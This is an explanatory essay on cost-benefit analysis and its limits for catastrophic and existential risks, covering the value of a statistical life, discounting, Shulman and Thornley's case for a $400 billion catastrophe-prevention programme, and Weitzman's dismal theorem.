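# Cost-benefit analysis and its limits for catastrophic and existential risk

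## How cost-benefit analysis works and why Baron defends it

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a policy by adding up its expected gains and losses in money. If the gains are larger, the analyst recommends the policy. Governments use the method mainly for health, safety and environmental rules, such as limits on arsenic in drinking water or requirements for safety equipment in cars. It grew out of welfare economics, which studies how different economic arrangements affect people's well-being. More recently, economists and philosophers have applied it to disasters that could kill most of humanity, including ones that artificial intelligence might cause, but they disagree about whether it still works for them.

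An analyst first lists what a policy would change, compared with leaving things as they are. She estimates how likely each change is, assigns it a value in money, scales down future values, and adds everything up. Assigning the money values causes most of the difficulty, because many things that regulation protects, above all human life, have no market price.

### Willingness to pay and the compensation test

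Economists fill the gap with willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. In *The value of a statistical life*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2013) defends the measure by starting with easy cases, in which everyone who benefits from a rule also pays for it. Suppose each person would pay at most $60 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of cancer from arsenic in tap water, and a rule that removes it adds $100 to each water bill. The rule forces people to buy something they would rather not buy, when they might have spent the $100 on food, medical care, or removing a larger risk. Sunstein thinks this is true even if people would pay more if they were less poor. Someone who would pay $120 if she were twice as rich is still worse off today when the government makes her pay $100 for something she values at $60.

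Most rules, however, help some people and hurt others, so the analyst has to weigh one group's gains against the other's losses. The usual tool is the compensation test, which goes back to the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Under this test, a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. This is possible when the winners' total willingness to pay exceeds the losers' total loss.

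Losses are also hard to value because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Sunstein gives the example of a public that would pay $25 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk but wants $100 to take on a new one. Lozada, an economist at the University of Utah, links Kaldor's and Hicks's measures to willingness to pay and willingness to accept, which is the least a person would take to put up with a loss. The analyst's choice between these measures can change the result.

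### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk prevents one death on average. The value of a statistical life is willingness to pay divided by the size of the cut in risk:

$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

A safety rule that prevents one expected death for $7 million passes, and one that costs $15 million fails. Writers on global catastrophe multiply the cutoff, called the value of a statistical life, by whole populations. It measures how people trade money for small changes in risk, so it doesn't show what a person would pay to escape certain death.

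US agencies base the value of a statistical life chiefly on labour-market data. If employers have to pay workers an extra $900, on average, to take on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $9 million. The Department of Transportation adopted $9.1 million in 2013. Wage data reflect choices made with real money. They also avoid the gap between what people would pay to avoid a risk and what they would accept to take it, because the premium that one worker collects for the risk is the premium that another forgoes by refusing it. But it is hard to isolate the part of a wage that compensates for danger, and the early labour-market studies that Sunstein lists gave values from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. The other source is contingent valuation, which means asking people in a survey what they would pay to reduce a risk. Survey questions can isolate the risk in question,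 but most respondents have never had to consider such a purchase.

### Discounting

Costs often come years before benefits. Analysts put the two on one footing with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they scale down future costs and benefits. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

*B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

If the rule saves the life 100 years from now, discounting at 2% a year divides the same $10 million by about 7.24, for a present value of about $1.4 million. Discounting at 7% divides it by about 868, for a present value of about $11,500. A rule that costs $1 million today therefore passes at 2%, but at 7% it costs almost 90 times its benefit.

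One reason for discounting is that money grows. A fund of $1.4 million that earns 2% a year reaches about $10 million in a century, so paying more than $1.4 million today for a $10 million benefit a century from now looks like a bad investment. Future people may also be richer, in which case an extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing. Neither reason implies that a death matters less because it comes later. Someone who cares about total wellbeing can discount future dollars without discounting future wellbeing, and over a century, the choice of whether to discount wellbeing can affect the result more than any other number in the analysis.

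### Baron's argument from utility

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies how people make decisions and where they go wrong. He is a utilitarian, and he values cost-benefit analysis as a way to approximate the choice a utilitarian would make. His argument spans several works, and each step needs separate support.

Cost-benefit analysis starts with the question of which policy is best. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, answers that it is the one that maximizes expected utility for everyone affected. Utility is a numerical measure of good, and expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, he compares a gamble that pays $16 or $4 with equal chances to a certain $9.50. If the utility of money is its square root, the gamble has an expected utility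 of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and the certain sum has about 3.08. The certain sum is therefore better, even though the gamble pays $10 on average.

Baron extends expected utility from one person to many with the example of a medical treatment that will probably cure a serious illness but may kill the patient, with the same odds for everyone. A single patient should weigh those odds by expected utility. For 1,000 patients, a 5% chance of death becomes 50 expected deaths, and the calculation becomes a sum over people. A rule for groups that gave a different answer could leave every member worse off. This argument is persuasive when everyone faces the same odds, but it is weaker for a policy that reliably helps some people at the expense of others, because a critic can refuse to add up utilities without making everybody worse off. For those cases, Baron argues that if a government passes over the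 option with the highest total utility, some people suffer a harm that no benefit to others makes up for. He applies the same standard when probabilities are obscure, since he thinks a best guess is good enough and deep uncertainty needs no separate rule.

Baron ranks moral principles below total utility. A review of his book *Against Bioethics* (2006) reports his view that the principles of applied bioethics have utilitarian roots, and that once people forget those roots, they apply the principles even where doing so fails to maximize utility.

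The next step is to connect utility with things an analyst can measure. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, asks how much money a life is worth, or a year of health, or an hour's relief from pain. He argues that if we knew the answers on average, we could design policies to maximize utility. For example, a health-care provider could fund every life-saving treatment that costs no more per year of life than its customers think worth paying. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes value as "something we can approximate in various ways, with different sorts of error".

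These claims are modest, and neither paper equates dollars with units of utility. The 1997 paper states that utility need not rise in proportion to money, and it reviews methods that measure utility without using money. Baron's textbook *Thinking and Deciding* has a section comparing cost-benefit analysis with decision analysis, which scores outcomes by utility. Baron's texts support the premise that carefully measured values can come close enough to utility to be useful. Sunstein similarly calls cost-benefit analysis "simply an imperfect means of assessing welfare effects".

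Cost-benefit analysis is imperfect, but it may still be better than unaided intuition, the alternative that worries Baron. In *Cost-benefit analysis can increase trust in decision makers*, Baron and Gurmankin argue that intuitive judgments differ systematically from what the analysis recommends, and that by its standard society could do more good for less money. One cause is omission bias, the preference for harm caused by inaction over a smaller harm caused by action. Baron's 2017 paper connects this bias with slow approval of new drugs and with the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a new technology is safe before regulators allow it. Both neglect the people who lose out because of the delay. Sunstein's *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* similarly defends the method as a way to correct thinking that focuses on benefits and overlooks costs.

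Judging intuition by cost-benefit analysis risks circularity, because any intuition that disagrees with the analysis counts as an error. Baron's better examples avoid this problem because they don't require putting a money value on life or health. Omission bias, for instance, can lead people to accept more deaths rather than fewer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but far fewer would do so to save $5 on a $125 item. Intuition plainly errs in such cases. It is harder to tell whether it errs more than a cost-benefit analysis with poor inputs, and the answer probably varies from policy to policy.

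### When a dollar is worth more to one person than to another

The step from money to utility is the easiest to attack. Economists commonly assume that the marginal utility of money, the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more dollar, falls as income rises. Baron agrees, and notes in the 2017 paper that money has more utility for the poor. Let utility be the natural logarithm of income, and take a policy that is worth $100 to someone who earns $100,000 and costs $60 to someone who earns $10,000. It passes the compensation test, because the winner could hand over $60 and keep $40. If no money changes hands, the changes in utility are:

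- winner: ln(100,100) − ln(100,000) ≈ +0.0010
- loser: ln(9,940) − ln(10,000) ≈ −0.0060

The loss is six times the gain, so the policy is a mistake by Baron's own standard, yet it passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, calls the method "notoriously insensitive to distributional concerns". It can also reject a policy that increases total welfare. Sunstein imagines a rule that makes poor workers much safer and raises prices for wealthy consumers, whose costs in dollars could exceed the benefits even though the workers gain more welfare than the consumers lose.

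The natural fix is to weight gains and losses by income before adding them. With logarithmic utility, a dollar gained or lost counts in inverse proportion to the person's income. Measured in the poorer person's dollars, the winner's $100 counts as $10 and the loser's $60 still counts as $60, so the policy fails. The US government briefly took up the idea. In *Utilitarianism comes to benefit-cost analysis*, the economist who blogs as John Q (2023) quoted draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget that derived each income group's weight from the ratio of its median income to the national median. In 2025, the government revoked its 2023 guidance and restored the 2003 version, which does not endorse weights.

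Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that no objective method can supply the weights. People's choices reveal which outcomes they prefer, but not how strongly. If a function *u*(*y*) of income describes someone's choices, so does any increasing transformation *f*[*u*(*y*)]. The marginal utility of income is then *f*′[*u*(*y*)] × *u*′(*y*), which depends on an *f* that nobody can observe.

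Researchers have tried to get round this, but Hammitt finds a strong assumption in each attempt. Some ask people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, which works only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. Others use income tax schedules, but these may reflect a special concern for the badly off as well as marginal utility. A popular shortcut is to infer marginal utility from people's dislike of financial risk, which Hammitt calls "logically flawed". Matthew Adler and the philosopher John Broome disagree, holding that a utility function that fits choices among gambles should count as a measure of wellbeing. Hammitt answers that this also assumes people are neutral towards risks to their own wellbeing. He concludes that someone has to choose the weights by judgment.

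The choice of weights matters little in the example above, because the policy lowers total utility as long as the poorer person's dollar counts for more than 1.67 times the richer person's. Under logarithmic utility it counts ten times as much, and under the square root about three times. If the loser's cost were $15 instead of $60, the policy would still fail under the logarithm but pass under the square root, so the choice of weights would determine the result. Leaving weights out is also a choice, because it counts a dollar the same in everyone's hands. Sunstein advises leaving redistribution to the income tax and departing from the unweighted result only in compelling cases. That is reasonable where the tax system does redistribute, and he accepts that the case for departing is stronger where it does not.

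### Stated values and the quantity of the good

Weights cannot correct an analysis if its dollar figures are unsound, and some of the most damaging evidence about those figures comes from Baron's own 1997 review. Its central finding is that the amount of a good barely affects what people say it is worth to them.

Baron describes a study in which Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. On average, people offered only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. Baron illustrates this with offers of $120 and $100, which come to $10 and $25 for each unit of risk reduction (1 in 100,000). If these were risks of death, the same people's offers would imply a value of a statistical life of $1 million or $2.5 million, depending on which device the survey mentioned. In his 2000 paper,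 Baron extends the pattern to smaller reductions. A cut of 0.44 in 100,000 would be worth about $69, or $156 per unit, and the value per unit could rise without limit as the reduction shrinks.

People's willingness to pay for public goods also responds too weakly to how much is provided. Daniel McFadden found that people would pay only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. When he instead asked whether they would pay a stated price, yes or no, a format that a US government panel had recommended, the difference fell to 34%. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that one group offered about as much for better rescue equipment and personnel as another group offered for a whole disaster preparedness programme that included them.

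Defenders of the surveys reply that people have limited budgets, and that a second wilderness may really matter less to them than the first. Baron and Joshua Greene tested this by asking how much compensation people would demand for a loss, which a budget does not limit. Those demands were also too insensitive to quantity. When asked for a price per death prevented, respondents gave about the same price whether the device prevented 1 death or 10 per million drivers, so the same people valued the same good quite differently when the question changed. Baron's explanation is that respondents judge by feel how important the type of good is, then choose a dollar figure to match.

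Baron thinks better methods can reduce the problem. Interviewers can ask respondents for values at several different quantities. They can also ask how large a benefit would justify a given price, or point out inconsistencies and let respondents resolve them. Some of these techniques have helped in experiments. Until they work reliably, the finding weakens his case, because cost-benefit analysis is supposed to correct intuition and surveys bring intuition back into the analysis. Values drawn from wages are less affected, but for goods that nobody trades, such as an endangered species, a survey may be the only source.

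### Experiments on trust

An agency that overrides public intuition also needs the public to tolerate it. Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that mock jurors were no more lenient towards a car company that had carried out a cost-benefit analysis before deciding against a safety improvement. They awarded higher damages when the company had used a higher value of life. Baron and Gurmankin thought his design was not sensitive enough to detect a benefit, partly because about 90% of his respondents awarded damages whatever the company had done. They ran four web experiments of their own.

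In the first study, 95 people, about a quarter of them men, answered questions on 32 screens about a $50 safety device for cars. The device would prevent either 5 or 50 serious injuries among 200,000 drivers. Each screen described two agencies, or two companies, that had made the same decision about it. Agency A knew the cost but did not try to find out the benefit. Agency B considered both, and on half the screens it also compared the device with other safety features. Respondents trusted B more, by 0.68 on a scale where 0 is neutral and each step is 1 unit, and only two people trusted A significantly more. Trust in B rose further when it had made the comparison, even among respondents who disagreed with the decision, for whom the increase was 0.34. If the agencies had rejected the device and injuries followed, respondents would have made A pay each victim $504,000 on average and B $440,000.

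Agency A makes for a weak comparison because it regulates safety without finding out whether the device makes anyone safer. A preference for B may only be a preference for agencies that check whether their rules work. A fairer test would have compared B with an agency that weighed the benefits in some other way, by expert judgment or by a rule about acceptable risk. B also calculates only a cost per injury prevented. It never puts a price on a life, which is the step people find most offensive and one that the company in Viscusi's study took. The finding about comparisons is better evidence because it depends on how thorough B was, but respondents who saw 32 nearly identical screens could easily notice what was changing. Baron and Gurmankin concede that the design may be unrealistic, and suggest that it resembles a public watching an agency change its practice. Their data also show signs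 of the problem from the 1997 review. When the device prevented ten times as many injuries, support for installing it rose only from 0.17 to 0.45 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

A second experiment, with 102 people and a story about health insurers, had similar results, although 6% of respondents trusted the less thorough company more. In the third, the researchers asked 105 people whether they would give power to an agency that would ban a contested medical procedure, such as cloning, or to one that would not. Respondents shifted towards the permissive agency after reading that a team of economists and other researchers had found that the procedure could do some good and would harm nobody. This was an easy test because there was no harm to weigh against the benefit.

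In the last experiment, which restored the trade-off, 178 people chose between two treatments for an epidemic disease that kills 10% of those who catch it. One cured everybody at $50,000 a case, and the other cured half at $8,000. The questionnaire listed the costs per life saved as $5 million and $1.6 million, which are ten times too high for that death rate, though the ratio between them is right. People were more willing to favour the cheaper treatment when voting on national policy, or when choosing which candidate to trust, than when choosing for themselves. Still, 20% picked the expensive treatment every time, and nobody consistently picked the cheaper, more cost-effective one.

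## The case that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on catastrophe

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, was one of the first to apply cost-benefit analysis to human extinction. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he used it on asteroid impacts and physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the planet. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he thought the method useful even where analysts can place only wide bounds on the probabilities. In 2007, Jason Matheny estimated that halving the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century would be worth far more than it cost. His estimate counted the lives of future generations, and he compared the cost per year of life saved with thresholds that governments use for people alive today.

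In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophe, even if only the present generation matters.

### The $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider three causes: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They propose that the US government pay for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. Their itemised costs come to $319.6 billion over ten years, with almost $300 billion for pandemics and at most $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. They round the total up to $400 billion.

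The benefit takes five steps to calculate:

- The programme cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
- The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of them. If Americans face the same risk as everyone else, the programme cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
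- At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years gives $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

Most of these inputs are cautious. The Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range. The calculation also assumes that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. It leaves out foreign lives and disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

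### What drives the result

If the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, its benefit is about 1.6 times its cost. The benefit is proportional to the cut in risk, so the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think that 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the larger cut, since the other two changes alone raise the ratio only to about 4.

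The size of the reduction in risk is a judgment, and nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but acknowledge that they don't have the space to defend the claim fully.

One way to judge whether $400 billion could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is to compare that cut with the total risk. The estimates of total risk come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance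 of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the risk for the decade, which doesn't seem too much to expect from $400 billion.

These estimates are old for a fast-moving subject. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059, though their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was only 5%. One of the pandemic estimates comes from a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The newest figures are from 2025 and come from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They include an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070. Spreading the risk evenly over time is also questionable, because the danger from AI may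 be concentrated in a few decades.

Other forecasters expect less danger. In a 2022 tournament, a group that included people with strong forecasting records put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 9%. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to these forecasts, valuing a life at $7 million and using a 3% discount rate. It estimates that removing 1% of the risk of such a disaster by 2050 would be worth up to $44 billion to the United States. A $400 billion programme would therefore have to remove about 9% of the risk to justify its cost. That is a harder target, although the calculation assumes that each disaster kills only 10% of people, when some would kill more.

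The pandemic measures have firmer support, because they may be worth their cost even if global catastrophes are left out of the calculation. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and cutting it by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. The once-a-century rate is based on very few pandemics, but it does have some historical evidence behind it.

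### Discount rates in federal guidance

US agencies take their discount rates for regulation from Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, agencies should report results at both 3% and 7%. In November 2023, OMB replaced it with a version that used a single default rate of 2% and dropped the 7% rate. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB reached 2% using newer data and almost the same method that gave 3% in 2003.

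The revision favoured distant benefits in other ways too. OMB (2023) modelled separate discount rates for effects more than 30 years away. An announcement on the American Economic Association's website gives default rates that fall from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the new text also explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live elsewhere, so counting them could have greatly increased the calculated benefit of preventing one.

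The 2023 text applied to newly proposed rules for less than a year. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Agencies therefore have to use discount rates of 3% and 7% again, as OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms. Much of Shulman and Thornley's programme is public spending, which falls under a separate circular, A-94. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, the budget director, Vought (2025), also revoked the 2023 version of that circular and reinstated the 1992 version, which sets a base discount rate of 7%.

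The 2003 Circular A-4 has no special procedure for catastrophic risk. An agency would have to estimate how much a rule lowers the probability of catastrophe and value the expected lives saved, as it would for any other uncertain benefit. If a rule affects future generations, the agency may add a calculation at a lower discount rate.

The return to a 7% discount rate matters far less for Shulman and Thornley's argument than it would for a benefit a century away, because the benefits they count arrive within ten years. Their $1.27 trillion is worth about $1.04 trillion today at 2% and $646 billion at 7%, and both figures exceed the cost.

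### The limited role of longtermism

Longtermism is the view that ensuring a good long-term future should be a high moral priority. A well-known argument for it starts from the enormous number of people who could live in the future. If their lives would be good, and a future with more good lives is better, then human extinction would be an overwhelming loss even apart from the deaths it caused.

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why governments shouldn't base policy on this argument. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable,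 meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it.

They also think that a government would lose little by using cost-benefit analysis instead. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as research on AI safety, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Suppose also that safer laboratory research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would then reduce it by only 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, and how steeply the returns fall in practice is unknown.

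Longtermism still has a role through altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. Sunstein and another legal scholar, Eric Posner, argue that cost-benefit analysis should include it. Shulman and Thornley agree, and apply it to refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they do poorly on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for them, the government should spend up to $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists may try to raise that figure by persuasion, but should not lobby for more than citizens are willing to pay.

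The figure would probably have to come from surveys, which brings back the problem Baron found. People might offer about $5 for refuges regardless of how much good the refuges would do.

Ord was among the critics when a draft appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He thought the political argument attacked a position that nobody seriously holds, since longtermists can accept limits on the sacrifices a government may demand. His own budget proposals were close to Shulman and Thornley's. He also saw nothing undemocratic in leaders acting on moral grounds before the public agrees, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley replied that he and Shulman object only to policies that go far beyond what citizens would pay for. He added that a government can't use more moderate longtermist arguments to work out how much risk reduction would justify spending a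 billion dollars. This is a good reply, because a treasury needs a cutoff and cost-benefit analysis supplies one.

Ord's criticisms of the numbers are harder to answer. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he thought its government valued a statistical life at about a fifth as much, so the programme would be worth only about $26 billion to Britain. He also pointed out that a package that barely passes on average probably contains parts that fail. The $10 billion of AI research would be justified if it cut the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, but some of the pandemic spending may never be worth its cost. A government that funded only the parts that pass might spend well under $400 billion.

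Thornley answered that the inputs were conservative and that countries could share the cost. He then added the paragraph with the 0.5-point estimate. That estimate would still justify most of the package, but it has no more evidence behind it than the 0.1-point figure.

### Small risks and large ones

A value of a statistical life estimated from small risks may not hold for large ones. Someone who would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay $7 million to avoid certain death, because she doesn't have it. The amount people will pay per unit of risk reduction therefore has to fall as the reduction grows. Multiplying $7 million by 330 million Americans gives $2,310 trillion, far more than the country could pay to prevent anything.

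The best reply is that the programme changes each person's risk only slightly, even though the catastrophe would be enormous. A cut of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is no larger than the risks that the wage studies cover. The objection is stronger against an attempt to price the whole 1% risk, because at $7 million a life, each American, including children, would have to be willing to pay $70,000 to remove it.

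Unlike an accident at work, a catastrophe also kills a person's family and destroys her society. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people would pay more to avoid such a death. They point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended higher values for preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents. The suggestion is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with cancer rather than a measurement of what people would pay to avoid dying in a catastrophe.

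Shulman and Thornley also repeat the calculation using a value for each year of healthy life, as health economists often do. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts have used since the 1990s without adjusting it for inflation, the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

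### Averting several catastrophes at once

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis considers one project at a time and assumes that the project leaves the rest of the economy much as it was. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can fail when projects are large. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer, so each further dollar they give up reduces their welfare by more. A second project that would be worth its cost on its own may then not be worth doing.

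In their example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at that date. Utility is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so it drops steeply as people get poorer. Consumption today is 1 if society does nothing.

| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
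| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Society would give up as much as 40% to avert one while the other still threatens, so each project passes when considered separately. But once society has paid to avert one, it would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost, so averting one is better than averting both.

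Starting with the best project and working down the list can miss the best set of projects. In another example with three catastrophes, one is the right choice if society can avert only one, yet the best policy overall is to avert only the other two. An analyst therefore has to compare whole sets of projects, and *N* catastrophes give 2^*N* sets.

Shulman and Thornley's programme is small enough to avoid most of this difficulty. Ord estimates that its $400 billion cost is about 2% of one year's US output, or 0.2% a year over the decade, which would hardly change the marginal utility of money. Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule for small projects, as long as there are not too many. In their model, the rule also holds for projects of any size if utility is logarithmic.

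The threat of one catastrophe can even strengthen the case for averting another. Without the second catastrophe in the example, society would give up only 33% of its consumption to avert the first, instead of 40%. The second threat makes people poorer in expectation, so losses from the first would matter more to them. The ordinary test is most likely to go wrong when a government considers measures that would take a large share of national income, or approves many smaller ones without adding up their costs.

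## The case that the method fails under fat tails and deep uncertainty

Shulman and Thornley's calculation multiplies a finite loss by a probability, and critics of cost-benefit analysis have challenged the use of both. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that if a loss has no known upper limit, the result depends on extreme outcomes for which there is almost no data. Researchers who study adaptation to climate change argue that for many long-term decisions, nobody has probabilities good enough to use.

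### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) stated his argument mathematically in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and called it the dismal theorem. The theorem concerns *C*, consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, with today's level set at 1.

Suppose ln *C*, the growth of consumption, follows a normal distribution, and analysts know its mean but not its spread, *s*. Weitzman loosely compares *s* to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Analysts must infer *s* from a limited number of observations and a prior belief that large values are unlikely. More observations make large values even less likely, but no finite number of observations rules them out.

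To forecast consumption, she averages over all possible values of *s*. A single normal distribution has a thin tail, in which the chance of extreme outcomes falls faster than exponentially. Averaging many of them, including a few very wide ones, produces a fat tail, in which that chance falls more slowly than exponentially. The resulting forecast is a Student's *t*-distribution, which looks almost the same as a normal distribution in the middle, where nearly all the data lie, and differs mainly at the extremes.

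Finally, Weitzman assumes that the marginal utility of consumption is *C*^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to her. As ln *C* falls, marginal utility rises exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre of the distribution. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite. Strictly, the theorem is about the value today of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption. If η is above 1, the same reasoning makes the expected loss of utility infinite too.

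Weitzman gets a finite answer by imposing a floor on consumption that does not come from the data. He derives the floor from the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction, a quantity similar to the value of a statistical life. For individuals, he puts the value of a statistical life at roughly 100 times yearly consumption per person, which gives a floor of about 1% of today's consumption when η is 2. Nobody has measured the corresponding figure for a civilisation. To remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, society should give up as much as 83% of its consumption if that figure is 1,000 times yearly consumption, but only up to 33% if it is 100 times.

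The climate figures in Weitzman's 2009 paper are now out of date. His theorem doesn't depend on them, but much of the alarm he drew from it did. He averaged 22 studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had cited in 2007, and took them to imply a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. Allowing for feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". In 2007, the IPCC considered a sensitivity of 2 to 4.5°C likely and did not exclude much higher values. Its 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, and gave 2 to 5°C as very likely, meaning a probability of at least 90%.

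### A small example

A simpler model shows how much the tail matters. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of today's level is *c*^*a*, and the loss from falling to that level is 1/*c*. The expected loss is then *a* ÷ (*a* − 1) if *a* is above 1, and infinite if *a* is 1 or less.

| *a* | Chance of losing more than 99% of consumption | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10% | 3 |
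| 1.1 | 0.63% | 11 |
| 1 | 1.00% | Infinite |

The expected loss is 11 if the chance of losing 99% of the world's consumption is 0.63%, and infinite if the chance is 1%, but no one could tell from historical records which probability is right.

A floor on consumption removes the infinity. With *a* = 1 and a floor *f*, the expected loss is 1 + ln(1/*f*), which is 5.6 for a floor of 0.01 and 14.8 for a floor of one millionth. Lowering the floor ten-thousandfold less than triples the expected loss. But if the loss is 1/*c*², the expected loss is 2/*f* − 1, and the same two floors give 199 and about 2 million. The floor matters more when the loss rises more steeply as consumption approaches zero.

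Weitzman's model has an even fatter tail than this example, because the chance that consumption falls below *c* shrinks only as an inverse power of ln(1/*c*), which is slower than *c*^*a* for any positive *a*.

### Nordhaus's reply and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and pioneer of climate economics, thought Weitzman had claimed too much. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that the theorem requires special assumptions about both utility and tails.

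He imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay that however small the chance of impact, even if it is 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when prevention is ruinously expensive. Treating extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad removes the infinite expected loss.

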